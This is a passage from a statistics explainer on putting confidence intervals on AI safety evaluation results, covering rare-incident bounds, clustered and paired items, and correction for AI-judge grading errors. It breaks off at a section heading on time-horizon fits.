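# Reporting uncertainty on fitted safety metrics and evaluation scores

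## What an interval on a safety score claims

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI systems for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. They call such a test an evaluation, or eval, and usually publish its result as a single number. Some add an interval, such as 1% to 13% for a rate of 4%. The interval describes how far chance could have moved the number, but its meaning depends on the kind of number and on which kinds of chance the evaluator took into account.

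A score, the simpler kind of number, is an average of graded outcomes. If an evaluator sends a chatbot 50 dangerous requests and a grader marks two of the answers as harmful, the score is 2/50, or 4%. A fitted metric such as the 50% time horizon, which measures how capable AI systems are, also requires fitting a curve to the outcomes. The evaluator gives the AI tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours and records which ones it completes. The evaluator then fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%. That length may be four hours even if no task in the set takes four hours. It depends on the curve as well as the outcomes, so a badly chosen curve can make it wrong, which is a source of error the 4% score doesn't have.

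### Estimate and estimand

The 4% is an exact description of the 50 graded answers and needs no interval unless it is used to estimate a quantity beyond those answers. That quantity, which the evaluator wants to know, is called the estimand. The estimator is the procedure for estimating it, and the estimate is the value the procedure produces.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted this vocabulary from guidelines for clinical trials. They objected that too many evaluations compute a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) without defining what the score estimates. In their framework, an evaluator must specify the metric, the population it applies to, how to acquire and clean the data, and how to average the results. For the chatbot, that means deciding what counts as harmful, whose requests matter, how to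 treat answers that the grader could not classify, and whether a plain average is adequate when the chatbot does far worse on one category of request than on the rest. Each choice changes the true value being estimated, so collecting more data will not correct a wrong choice.

### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

Suppose the estimand is the share of harmful answers over all requests of the same kind. Another evaluator who drew 50 other requests might well get a rate other than 4%. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repeats of the whole evaluation. When the estimate is an average over many items, the repeated estimates form a bell curve around the true value, and the textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For two harmful answers in 50, the standard error is about 2.8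 percentage points, so the textbook interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a rate cannot be negative. The conference checklist reproduced in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) warns authors against this kind of error bar. Better methods exist for rates, and the definition of a confidence interval is the same whichever method is used.

That definition goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) restates it: a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The share of samples in which the procedure succeeds is called its coverage. If a thousand evaluators each drew 50 fresh requests and applied a 95% procedure, about 950 would get an interval that contains the true rate, but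 none could tell from the interval alone whether theirs did.

A particular 95% confidence interval does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Neyman considered whether an interval already computed contains the true value with the stated probability, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative". Morey and colleagues show why with a contrived procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the procedure reports the interval from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Over repeated samples, the reported interval contains the average half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But neither output has a 50% chance of being right, because the infinite interval always contains the average and the empty one never does.

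Most people misinterpret confidence intervals, including people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Which readings count as errors is somewhat disputed. In another of the studies, García-Pérez and colleagues defended a version of the probability reading as correct, but Lytsy and colleagues reject that defence.

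The error matters in practice. Suppose the last ten versions of a chatbot each gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and a small test of the eleventh gives a 95% interval with an upper end of 9%. The 95% is how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true rate, and the procedure ignores the earlier ten versions. If little changed in the eleventh version, a sensible reader would put the chance that this interval misses the true rate well above 5%.

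The interval also does not predict the next result. According to a calculation in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, if a second evaluator repeats the test with the same number of new items, the new score will fall inside the old 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both scores have their own error. The 95% figure itself holds only if every assumption used to calculate the interval is correct, a condition in the same guide that matters more for AI evaluations than the arithmetic does.

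### Likelihood and the credible interval

We can construct an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability, but this requires an additional assumption. A coin example shows how it works.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in ten tosses. If *p* is its chance of heads, the probability of that exact sequence of tosses is

*p*³(1 − *p*)⁷.

This expression is the likelihood when the tosses are held fixed and *p* varies. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is 3 ln *p* + 7 ln(1 − *p*). Logarithms turn long products into sums, which helps when a data set has thousands of outcomes. The log-likelihood is −6.93 at *p* = 0.5 and −6.11 at *p* = 0.3, so the tosses are about 2.3 times as probable under a bias of 0.3 as under a fair coin. The slope of the log-likelihood, 3/*p* − 7/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.3, where the curve peaks. This value of *p* is the maximum-likelihood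 estimate. With no heads, the curve peaks at the edge, *p* = 0, as the textbook chapter *Likelihoods* points out, so the estimate is zero. A chatbot that gave no harmful answers in 50 tries would therefore have an estimated rate of zero, though few people would conclude that it will never give one.

The chatbot's answers behave like coin tosses, each with probability *p* of being harmful. The likelihood of two harmful answers in 50 is *p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁸, which is highest at *p* = 4%, so the plain score is already a maximum-likelihood estimate. Fitting a time horizon involves two unknowns, the curve's position and its steepness, and a computer searches for the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

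The likelihood is still not a probability for *p*. To get one, the evaluator needs a prior, which states how probable each value of *p* was before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally probable, two harmful answers in 50 give a 95% credible interval from about 1.2% to 13.5%, and an evaluator who accepts that prior can say that the true rate lies there with 95% probability. A prior based on the ten earlier versions at 20% would give a higher range from the same 50 answers. People can reasonably disagree about the prior, so a credible interval means little unless the report states the prior.

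Many evaluators compute their intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a data set of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary across fresh samples.

### These 500 questions, or questions like these

Coverage describes repeated samples, so its meaning depends on what changes from one imagined repeat to the next. With a benchmark of 500 questions, the evaluator may want to know how well the AI does on these 500 or how well it would do on questions like these. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both can be the same number, but their intervals differ.

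Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the arithmetic. Every question has its own average score, the one the AI would reach over endless attempts, and single attempts scatter around that average. The variance of a score therefore has one part from the choice of questions and another from the luck of the attempts. In Miller's worked example the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the two parts 1/12 and 1/6 per question. More attempts shrink the 1/6 and leave the 1/12 alone. For 500 questions, the 95% intervals then have these half-widths, in percentage points:

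| Attempts per question | These 500 questions | Questions like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 | ±4.4 |
| 10 | ±1.1 | ±2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.5 |

With enough attempts, an evaluator can know the score on the fixed set exactly and still be unsure of the score on the wider population by 2.5 points. Only more questions can reduce that uncertainty. The usual formula, with one attempt per question, gives the ±4.4, which is too wide for someone interested only in the fixed set. NIST found the same pattern in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, where some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

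The fixed set is sometimes the right target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, and a short list of specific requests that a developer has promised to block would be another. Most safety claims are about a wider population of requests, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen, and the calculation assumes the questions are drawn from it at random. Testers who write dangerous requests by hand do not draw at random from what attackers will send. At best, their interval covers more requests by the same people in the same style, and the formula can't be used to determine how attackers' requests compare.

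### Other sources of variation

Questions and attempts are two items on a longer list. An interval may include any of the following, or leave it out.

- The choice of test items. Wang imagines two AIs that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness and get 50 and 52 right. The luck of which questions came up gives each count a standard deviation of 5, so the lead of two means very little.
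- Repeated attempts at the same item. Turning the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a language model's output) down to zero does not remove this variation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, notes that outputs still vary, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.
- Grader error, whether the grader is a person or another AI. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in severity between human raters accounted for 27–33% of the variance in ratings. Those people were rating the test items and not an AI's answers, but there is little reason to expect judges of harmful answers to be more uniform.
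- The prompt, and the scaffold, meaning the software that gives an AI its tools and runs it step by step.
- The training run. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) treats a finetuned model as one draw from all the models that the same training could have produced. This matters for a claim about a training method. For a claim about one released system it does not, since that system is the only one in question.
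- The model that the evaluator fits. A different curve through the same successes and failures may give a different time horizon, and an interval that takes the curve for granted cannot show it.

The usual standard error covers variation from the choice of items, random variation between attempts, and grader error that varies randomly from item to item. A consistently lenient grader lowers the measured rate of harmful answers, and the interval shifts with the score without revealing the bias. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

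An interval doesn't have to cover every source of variation, as long as the paper states which ones it covers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, does this well. It computes bootstrap intervals by resampling the test scenarios 2,000 times, and states that these intervals reflect only the choice of scenarios. It reports variation between runs separately, as rates of agreement, and declares variation between prompts out of scope.

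### How evaluations came to carry error bars

Until recently, most published scores had no interval. When Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in November 2024, papers customarily printed the highest score in bold. Miller named two exceptions: Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Even the Llama intervals were probably too narrow on some tests where many questions shared one passage of text, and too wide on others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argued to a wider audience that evaluations should estimate the average over all possible questions, and that the observed average depends partly on the "luck of the draw" in which questions were chosen.

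Corrections to Miller's formula soon followed. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accepted this approach for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argued that it fails on small specialised ones. If so, the formula is unreliable for a test with 50 requests. Wang then measured the separate sources of noise across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, random variation between attempts typically adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does, so repeating the attempts is often worthwhile. Some safety research also began to report intervals. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception by language models, gives bootstrap intervals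 for all its main metrics.

Government bodies followed in 2026, largely acknowledging that the matter was unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the research, calls adoption uneven. The NAAIMES guide of July 2026 tells evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and leaves the choice to them. It mainly covers capability tests. It excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of how often a system misbehaves, which are the tests that produce numbers like two in 50.

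## Pass rates and incident rates

Pass rates often fall in the middle of the range from 0 to 100%, while incident rates, such as the share of harmful answers from a well-trained chatbot, are usually close to zero. The most common formula for a confidence interval works well for mid-range rates but badly for rates near 0 or 100%.

### The normal approximation

Suppose a chatbot answers each of *n* requests harmfully with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an evaluator records 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. A single record has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent records add up, so the count of harmful answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

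SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, so they use the observed rate, *p̂*, instead. The textbook interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 SE, is called the normal-approximation interval. For two harmful answers in 50, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 50), or 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%.

The interval's upper end is too low, which is a more serious problem than the impossible negative part, since an evaluator could cut that off. A chatbot with a true rate of 12% would give two or fewer harmful answers in 50 about 5% of the time, often enough that a 95% interval should include 12%. The formula excludes 12% because it uses the standard error at the observed rate of 4% for every possible true rate, although at 12% the standard error would be 4.6 points.

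A test that happens to find few harmful answers gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the true rate is 4%, about 13% of evaluators who each send 50 requests will see no harmful answers, calculate a standard error of zero and report an interval from 0% to 0%. By exact calculation, the "95%" interval contains the true rate 87% of the time in this case.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

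E. B. Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927: calculate the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. A candidate *p* belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within *z* = 1.96 of the standard errors that *p* itself implies, that is, if |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

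[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / [ 1 + *z*²/*n* ]

Two harmful answers in 50 is a rate of 4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.1% to 13.5%. The interval extends much further above 4% than below it because the standard error grows from 1.5 percentage points at the lower end to 4.8 at the upper end.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. For two harmful answers in 50, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Because counts are whole numbers, the coverage is usually above 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary.

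| Method | 2 harmful in 50 | 0 harmful in 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 4%, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% | 87% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 3.7% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 99% |

A flat prior gives a credible interval of 1.2% to 13.5%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. An interval based on the log-likelihood also extends further above the estimate than below it.

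A Wilson interval is generally not centred on the observed rate, so printing it in a table as the rate plus or minus a half-width misplaces its ends. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against harmful multi-turn conversations, follows good practice in giving Wilson intervals for its rates of safe responses, but prints them in this format. The error is small there because each test has 500 or more dialogues and the rates are not close to 0% or 100%. For two harmful answers in 50, the same format would give 4% ± 6.2 points, a range that includes negative rates. Printing both ends of the interval avoids this.

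### No incidents at all

A test with no harmful answers still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3. For 100 clean answers, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule of three gives 3%. Both are one-sided 95% bounds, so they are lower than the upper ends in the table, which come from intervals that leave 2.5% on each side.

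The rule became known through medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that observing zero events does not mean the risk is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate. An evaluator needs about 2,995 clean answers to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

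Even 3,000 requests may not be enough for a chatbot that should pass. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of a clean run of 3,000 is only about 22%, and after a single harmful answer the evaluator needs roughly 4,740 requests to support the same claim. Short tests, by contrast, are too easy to pass. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 gets through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time. A clean AdvBench result is 0.77 times as probable at that rate as at 1 in 2,000 (the likelihood ratio), so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. Tests of this size are still useful for higher rates, since 299 clean answers are enough to support "below 1 in 100", and Kaur objects to dismissing them altogether.

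All of this requires knowing the number of requests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results in AI developers' published documents and found that some had no denominator. A bare "0%" may not mean there were no harmful answers, since two in 500 also rounds to 0%.

### How well the intervals perform

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. They repeated this five times. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse at smaller sizes. The Wilson interval and a credible interval with a flat prior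 stayed close to their stated coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the credible interval.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over rates from 0 to 1, and the normal formula suits most of those rates. The shortfall can be larger when incidents are rare. For a true incident rate of 2%, the normal interval from 100 requests has a coverage of about 87%.

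Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar tests with more rates near the ends. The paper introduces evalstats, an open-source software package that chooses an interval method according to the type of data and the sample size. Arawjo simulated pass rates from 2% to 98%, then repeated the test with real results by drawing small random subsets from large benchmarks and treating the average over the whole benchmark as the truth. The coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was as follows:

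| Items | Normal, simulated | Normal, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The normal interval probably did better on real data because fewer of the real pass rates were extreme. In the worst simulated setting, it contained the true rate 17% of the time, compared with 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. evalstats uses Wilson for single rates and gives no interval below 15 items. An evaluator who would much rather overstate a risk than understate it could reasonably accept wider intervals to get Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee.

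Miller nevertheless recommends the normal approximation, and his reasons hold for the benchmarks he has in mind. The central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, including partial credit, for which Wilson's formula was not designed. The same approach extends to grouped questions and to comparisons between models. With thousands of questions and a pass rate well away from 0% and 100%, the choice hardly matters. For a pass rate of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues reply that the alternatives are as easy to run and no worse on large samples.

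The normal approximation can be inaccurate for incident rates even with many requests, because its accuracy depends on the number of incidents. Two harmful answers in 5,000 give a normal interval from −0.02% to 0.10% and a Wilson interval from 0.01% to 0.15%. The normal interval extends below zero, as it does for two in 50, though by less.

### Items that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume independent items. Evaluators often write a few templates for harmful requests and produce many variants of each, and a chatbot that falls for one variant will probably fall for its siblings. Such a group is a cluster, and Miller borrows a correction for clusters from the social sciences. If *s* is the score of an item and *s̄* the average over all *n* items, then

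SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster )

When two items in a cluster both score above average, or both below, their product is positive and the standard error grows.

If ten templates with five variants each produce 10 harmful answers out of 50, the rate is 20% and the ordinary standard error is 5.7 percentage points. If all ten harmful answers came from two templates, the clustered standard error is 12.6 points. Ten independent requests would give the same standard error, because the other four variants of each template added no information.

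The effect also appears on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44. Clustering nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages, but added only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

The correction is reliable only with a fair number of clusters. If each of the ten templates had produced exactly one harmful answer, the products would cancel the ordinary variance and the formula would give a standard error of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals did not reach their stated coverage on small data sets. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster reached it at every size.

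Miller's formula also fails when a test records no failures, because every score equals the average and all the products are zero. Kaur uses a rougher method, the design effect 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 answers without a failure carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends modeling the clustering for the final figure.

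### Repeated attempts at one item

Repeated answers to the same request form the tightest clusters of all. If an evaluator sends each of 50 requests 20 times, *n* in the formula should not be 1,000, because the 20 answers to one request share everything that makes it easy or hard to refuse. Repeating a request also provides no evidence about requests that the evaluator never sent.

Miller averages the attempts at each item and computes the standard error across the item averages. Suppose again that the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. With 50 items and 20 attempts each, the correct standard error is 4.3 points, while pooling all 1,000 answers gives 1.6. A single attempt per item gives 7.1, so the repeats reduce the error, but by less than 950 extra items would. Lowering the temperature to remove the randomness doesn't help. In Miller's example, it turns the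 variation between attempts into variation between items, which repeats can't reduce.

Repeats do improve the measurement of each item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under different random seeds and temperatures. A single response disagreed with the majority verdict of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses disagreed on about 5%. The majority verdict is itself a choice of estimand, and a lenient one, because a prompt that draws a harmful response in four of 20 attempts counts as safe.

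Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* found the same problem elsewhere. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and even a hundred failures at one task bound the success rate for that task only. Anthropic and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded.

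By Kaur's count, an expert human attacker who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one trial. A second trial must start over, with another operator or no memory of the first trial.

### Two systems on the same items

Many safety claims are comparisons, such as a claim that a new version gives fewer harmful answers than the old one. If the two versions received separate sets of requests, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both received the same requests, this formula wastes information, because a request that tempts one version probably tempts the other. Miller's paired formula works on the difference *dᵢ* between the two scores on each item:

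SE(paired) = √( [ sum of (*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1) ] / *n* )

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 requests to both versions. The old one gives 20 harmful answers (10%) and the new one gives 10 (5%). Eight requests get harmful answers from both versions, 12 from only the old one and two from only the new one. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval for the improvement from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the new version might be no better. The paired analysis uses the difference on each request, which is +1 for 12 requests, −1 for two and 0 for the other 186. Its standard error is 1.8 points, and its interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points. Both analyses use the same answers, but only the paired one supports the claim of an improvement. If the requests also come in clusters, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences.

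This is still a normal approximation, and only the 14 disagreements provide information about which version is safer. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried on paired data fell well short of its stated coverage on small samples, and recommended a Bayesian model of the pairs. Arawjo tested that model against an older method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying the normal formula. In the worst simulated setting, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the Bayesian model. evalstats therefore uses Bonett–Price, which gives an interval of 1.1 to 8.8 points in the example.

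An evaluator can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. Miller's formula is

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, *ω*² is the variance across items of the true difference between the systems, *σ*² is the variance between attempts at the same item, and *K* is the number of attempts. The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *ω*² = 1/9 and no variation between attempts, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items. In another of Miller's examples, making ten attempts instead of one at each of 198 items reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

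Detecting an improvement takes far more prompts when the harm is rare. According to Kaur, showing that a new version has halved a 1% incident rate takes about 3,700 prompts per version if the two versions are tested on different prompts. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, an evaluator would detect that improvement less than a quarter of the time.

### When the grader makes mistakes

This section has so far assumed that the grader makes no errors. In practice, an AI judge often decides which answers are harmful, and two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it lets pass.

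Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, which flags 5% of a chatbot's answers. It flags 90% of the harmful answers and 3% of the harmless ones, so if the true rate is *θ*, the flagged share is 0.90*θ* + 0.03(1 − *θ*). Solving for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

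Among 1,000 answers, about 23 are harmful. The judge flags 21 of these but also flags 29 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong even though it classifies about 97% of answers correctly. If a chatbot never gave a harmful answer, the judge would still flag about 3% of its answers.

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and both estimates have their own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes all three sources. Write *p̂* for the flagged share of *n* answers, *q*₁ for sensitivity measured on *m*₁ harmful answers, and *q*₀ for specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless ones:

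Var = [ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers, and people had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones to measure its errors. An evaluator who treats the measured sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.97) as exact gets a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The full formula gives 2.1 points, and about 85% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.95, which 100 labels cannot rule out, false alarms alone could account for all the flags. With the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 0% to 5.8%. Grading another 10,000 answers with the same judge would hardly narrow this interval.

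The paper's own simulation used 1,000 test answers, 200 human labels and a weaker judge. For most true rates, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

More human labels would help, particularly on harmless answers. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, people would label about ten harmless answers for each harmful one in this example, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers, without using the judge, would lower it to 1.1 points. The correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough and the true rate is not too close to 0 or 1. For rare harms, even a judge that is right 97% of the time may make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues assessed seven AI judges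 using human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone.

evalstats corrects AI judges in another way, through a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the test answers themselves. The software takes the judge's rate over all answers and adds the average gap between human and judge on the subset. If the judge flags 5% of 1,000 answers, and people who read 200 of them find five harmful where the judge flagged ten, the gap is −2.5 points and the corrected rate is 2.5%. The interval includes the sampling error of the gap. evalstats also gives the judge less weight when it tracks the human labels poorly, so a bad judge should do little harm, at least once there are enough labels.

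The gain depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between judge and human labels. Arawjo advises evaluators to aim for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and to stop using the judge if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a *ρ*² of about 0.36 at this low incident rate, so human labels on 200 of 1,000 answers would give about the same precision as 280 human labels without the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, and evalstats reports nothing with fewer than 15.

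Lee and colleagues criticise prediction-powered inference because it becomes biased when the share of harmful answers differs between the labelled set and the test. Their correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Their objection matters when an evaluator reuses old labels, but much less for evalstats, which requires a random sample from the current test. Neither method is safe if the evaluator measures the judge on crude requests and then uses it on subtle ones.

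An AI judge's scores need correction even when they agree closely with human scores, especially when they are used for comparisons. Arawjo had six AI judges grade 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores had what researchers conventionally call substantial agreement with those of trained human raters, but a standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). The human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had marked one topic too generously. After correction, the test found a difference in 5% of 300 repetitions with freshly drawn human labels, which matches its intended false-alarm rate.

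The same thing can happen with two chatbots if a judge is more lenient towards one style of writing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same error rates for both without justification, and recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. It also warns that corrections become unstable with weak judges, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the judge in the example, this divisor is 0.87, which enlarges errors only slightly. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60, it is 0.3, which more than triples any sampling error in the flagged share.

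## Local intervals from the curvature at the best fit

An evaluator reads a time horizon off a fitted curve, so the formula for the standard error of a rate doesn't apply to it directly. Most fitting software instead calculates standard errors from how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak. The sharper the bend, the faster the fit worsens as parameter values move away from the estimate, and the smaller the standard error.

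### From curvature to a standard error

For two harmful answers in 50, the log-likelihood is 2 ln *p* + 48 ln(1 − *p*). Its second derivative, which measures its curvature, is −2/*p*² − 48/(1 − *p*)², or about −1,302 at the estimate of 4%. Reversing the sign gives the observed information, *J*. The standard error is 1/√*J* = 1/√1,302, or 2.8 percentage points, which matches the textbook formula. The match is exact because, for a rate, *J* at the estimate always equals *n*/(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)), as Geyer (2023) shows in *Stat 5421 Notes*.

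The reciprocal comes from treating the peak as a parabola. Close to the estimate *θ̂*, the log-likelihood is roughly its maximum minus ½*J*(*θ* − *θ̂*)², and the exponential of that expression is a bell curve with variance 1/*J*. A large-sample theorem connects this shape to repeated sampling. If the model is right, estimates from fresh samples approximately follow a bell curve around the true value, also with variance 1/*J*. The 95% interval is therefore

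*θ̂* ± 1.96/√*J*

Statisticians call this a Wald interval. It is local because it uses only the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit. It also takes very little compute, which is why *NoLimits.jl* (2026), a modelling package, makes it the default for likelihood-based fits.

A model with several parameters has a second derivative for every pair of them, and these form a square matrix called the Hessian. Reversing its sign gives the information matrix, and inverting that gives the estimated covariance matrix. The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each parameter, and the other entries show how the errors in different parameters move together.

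### A horizon from forty tasks

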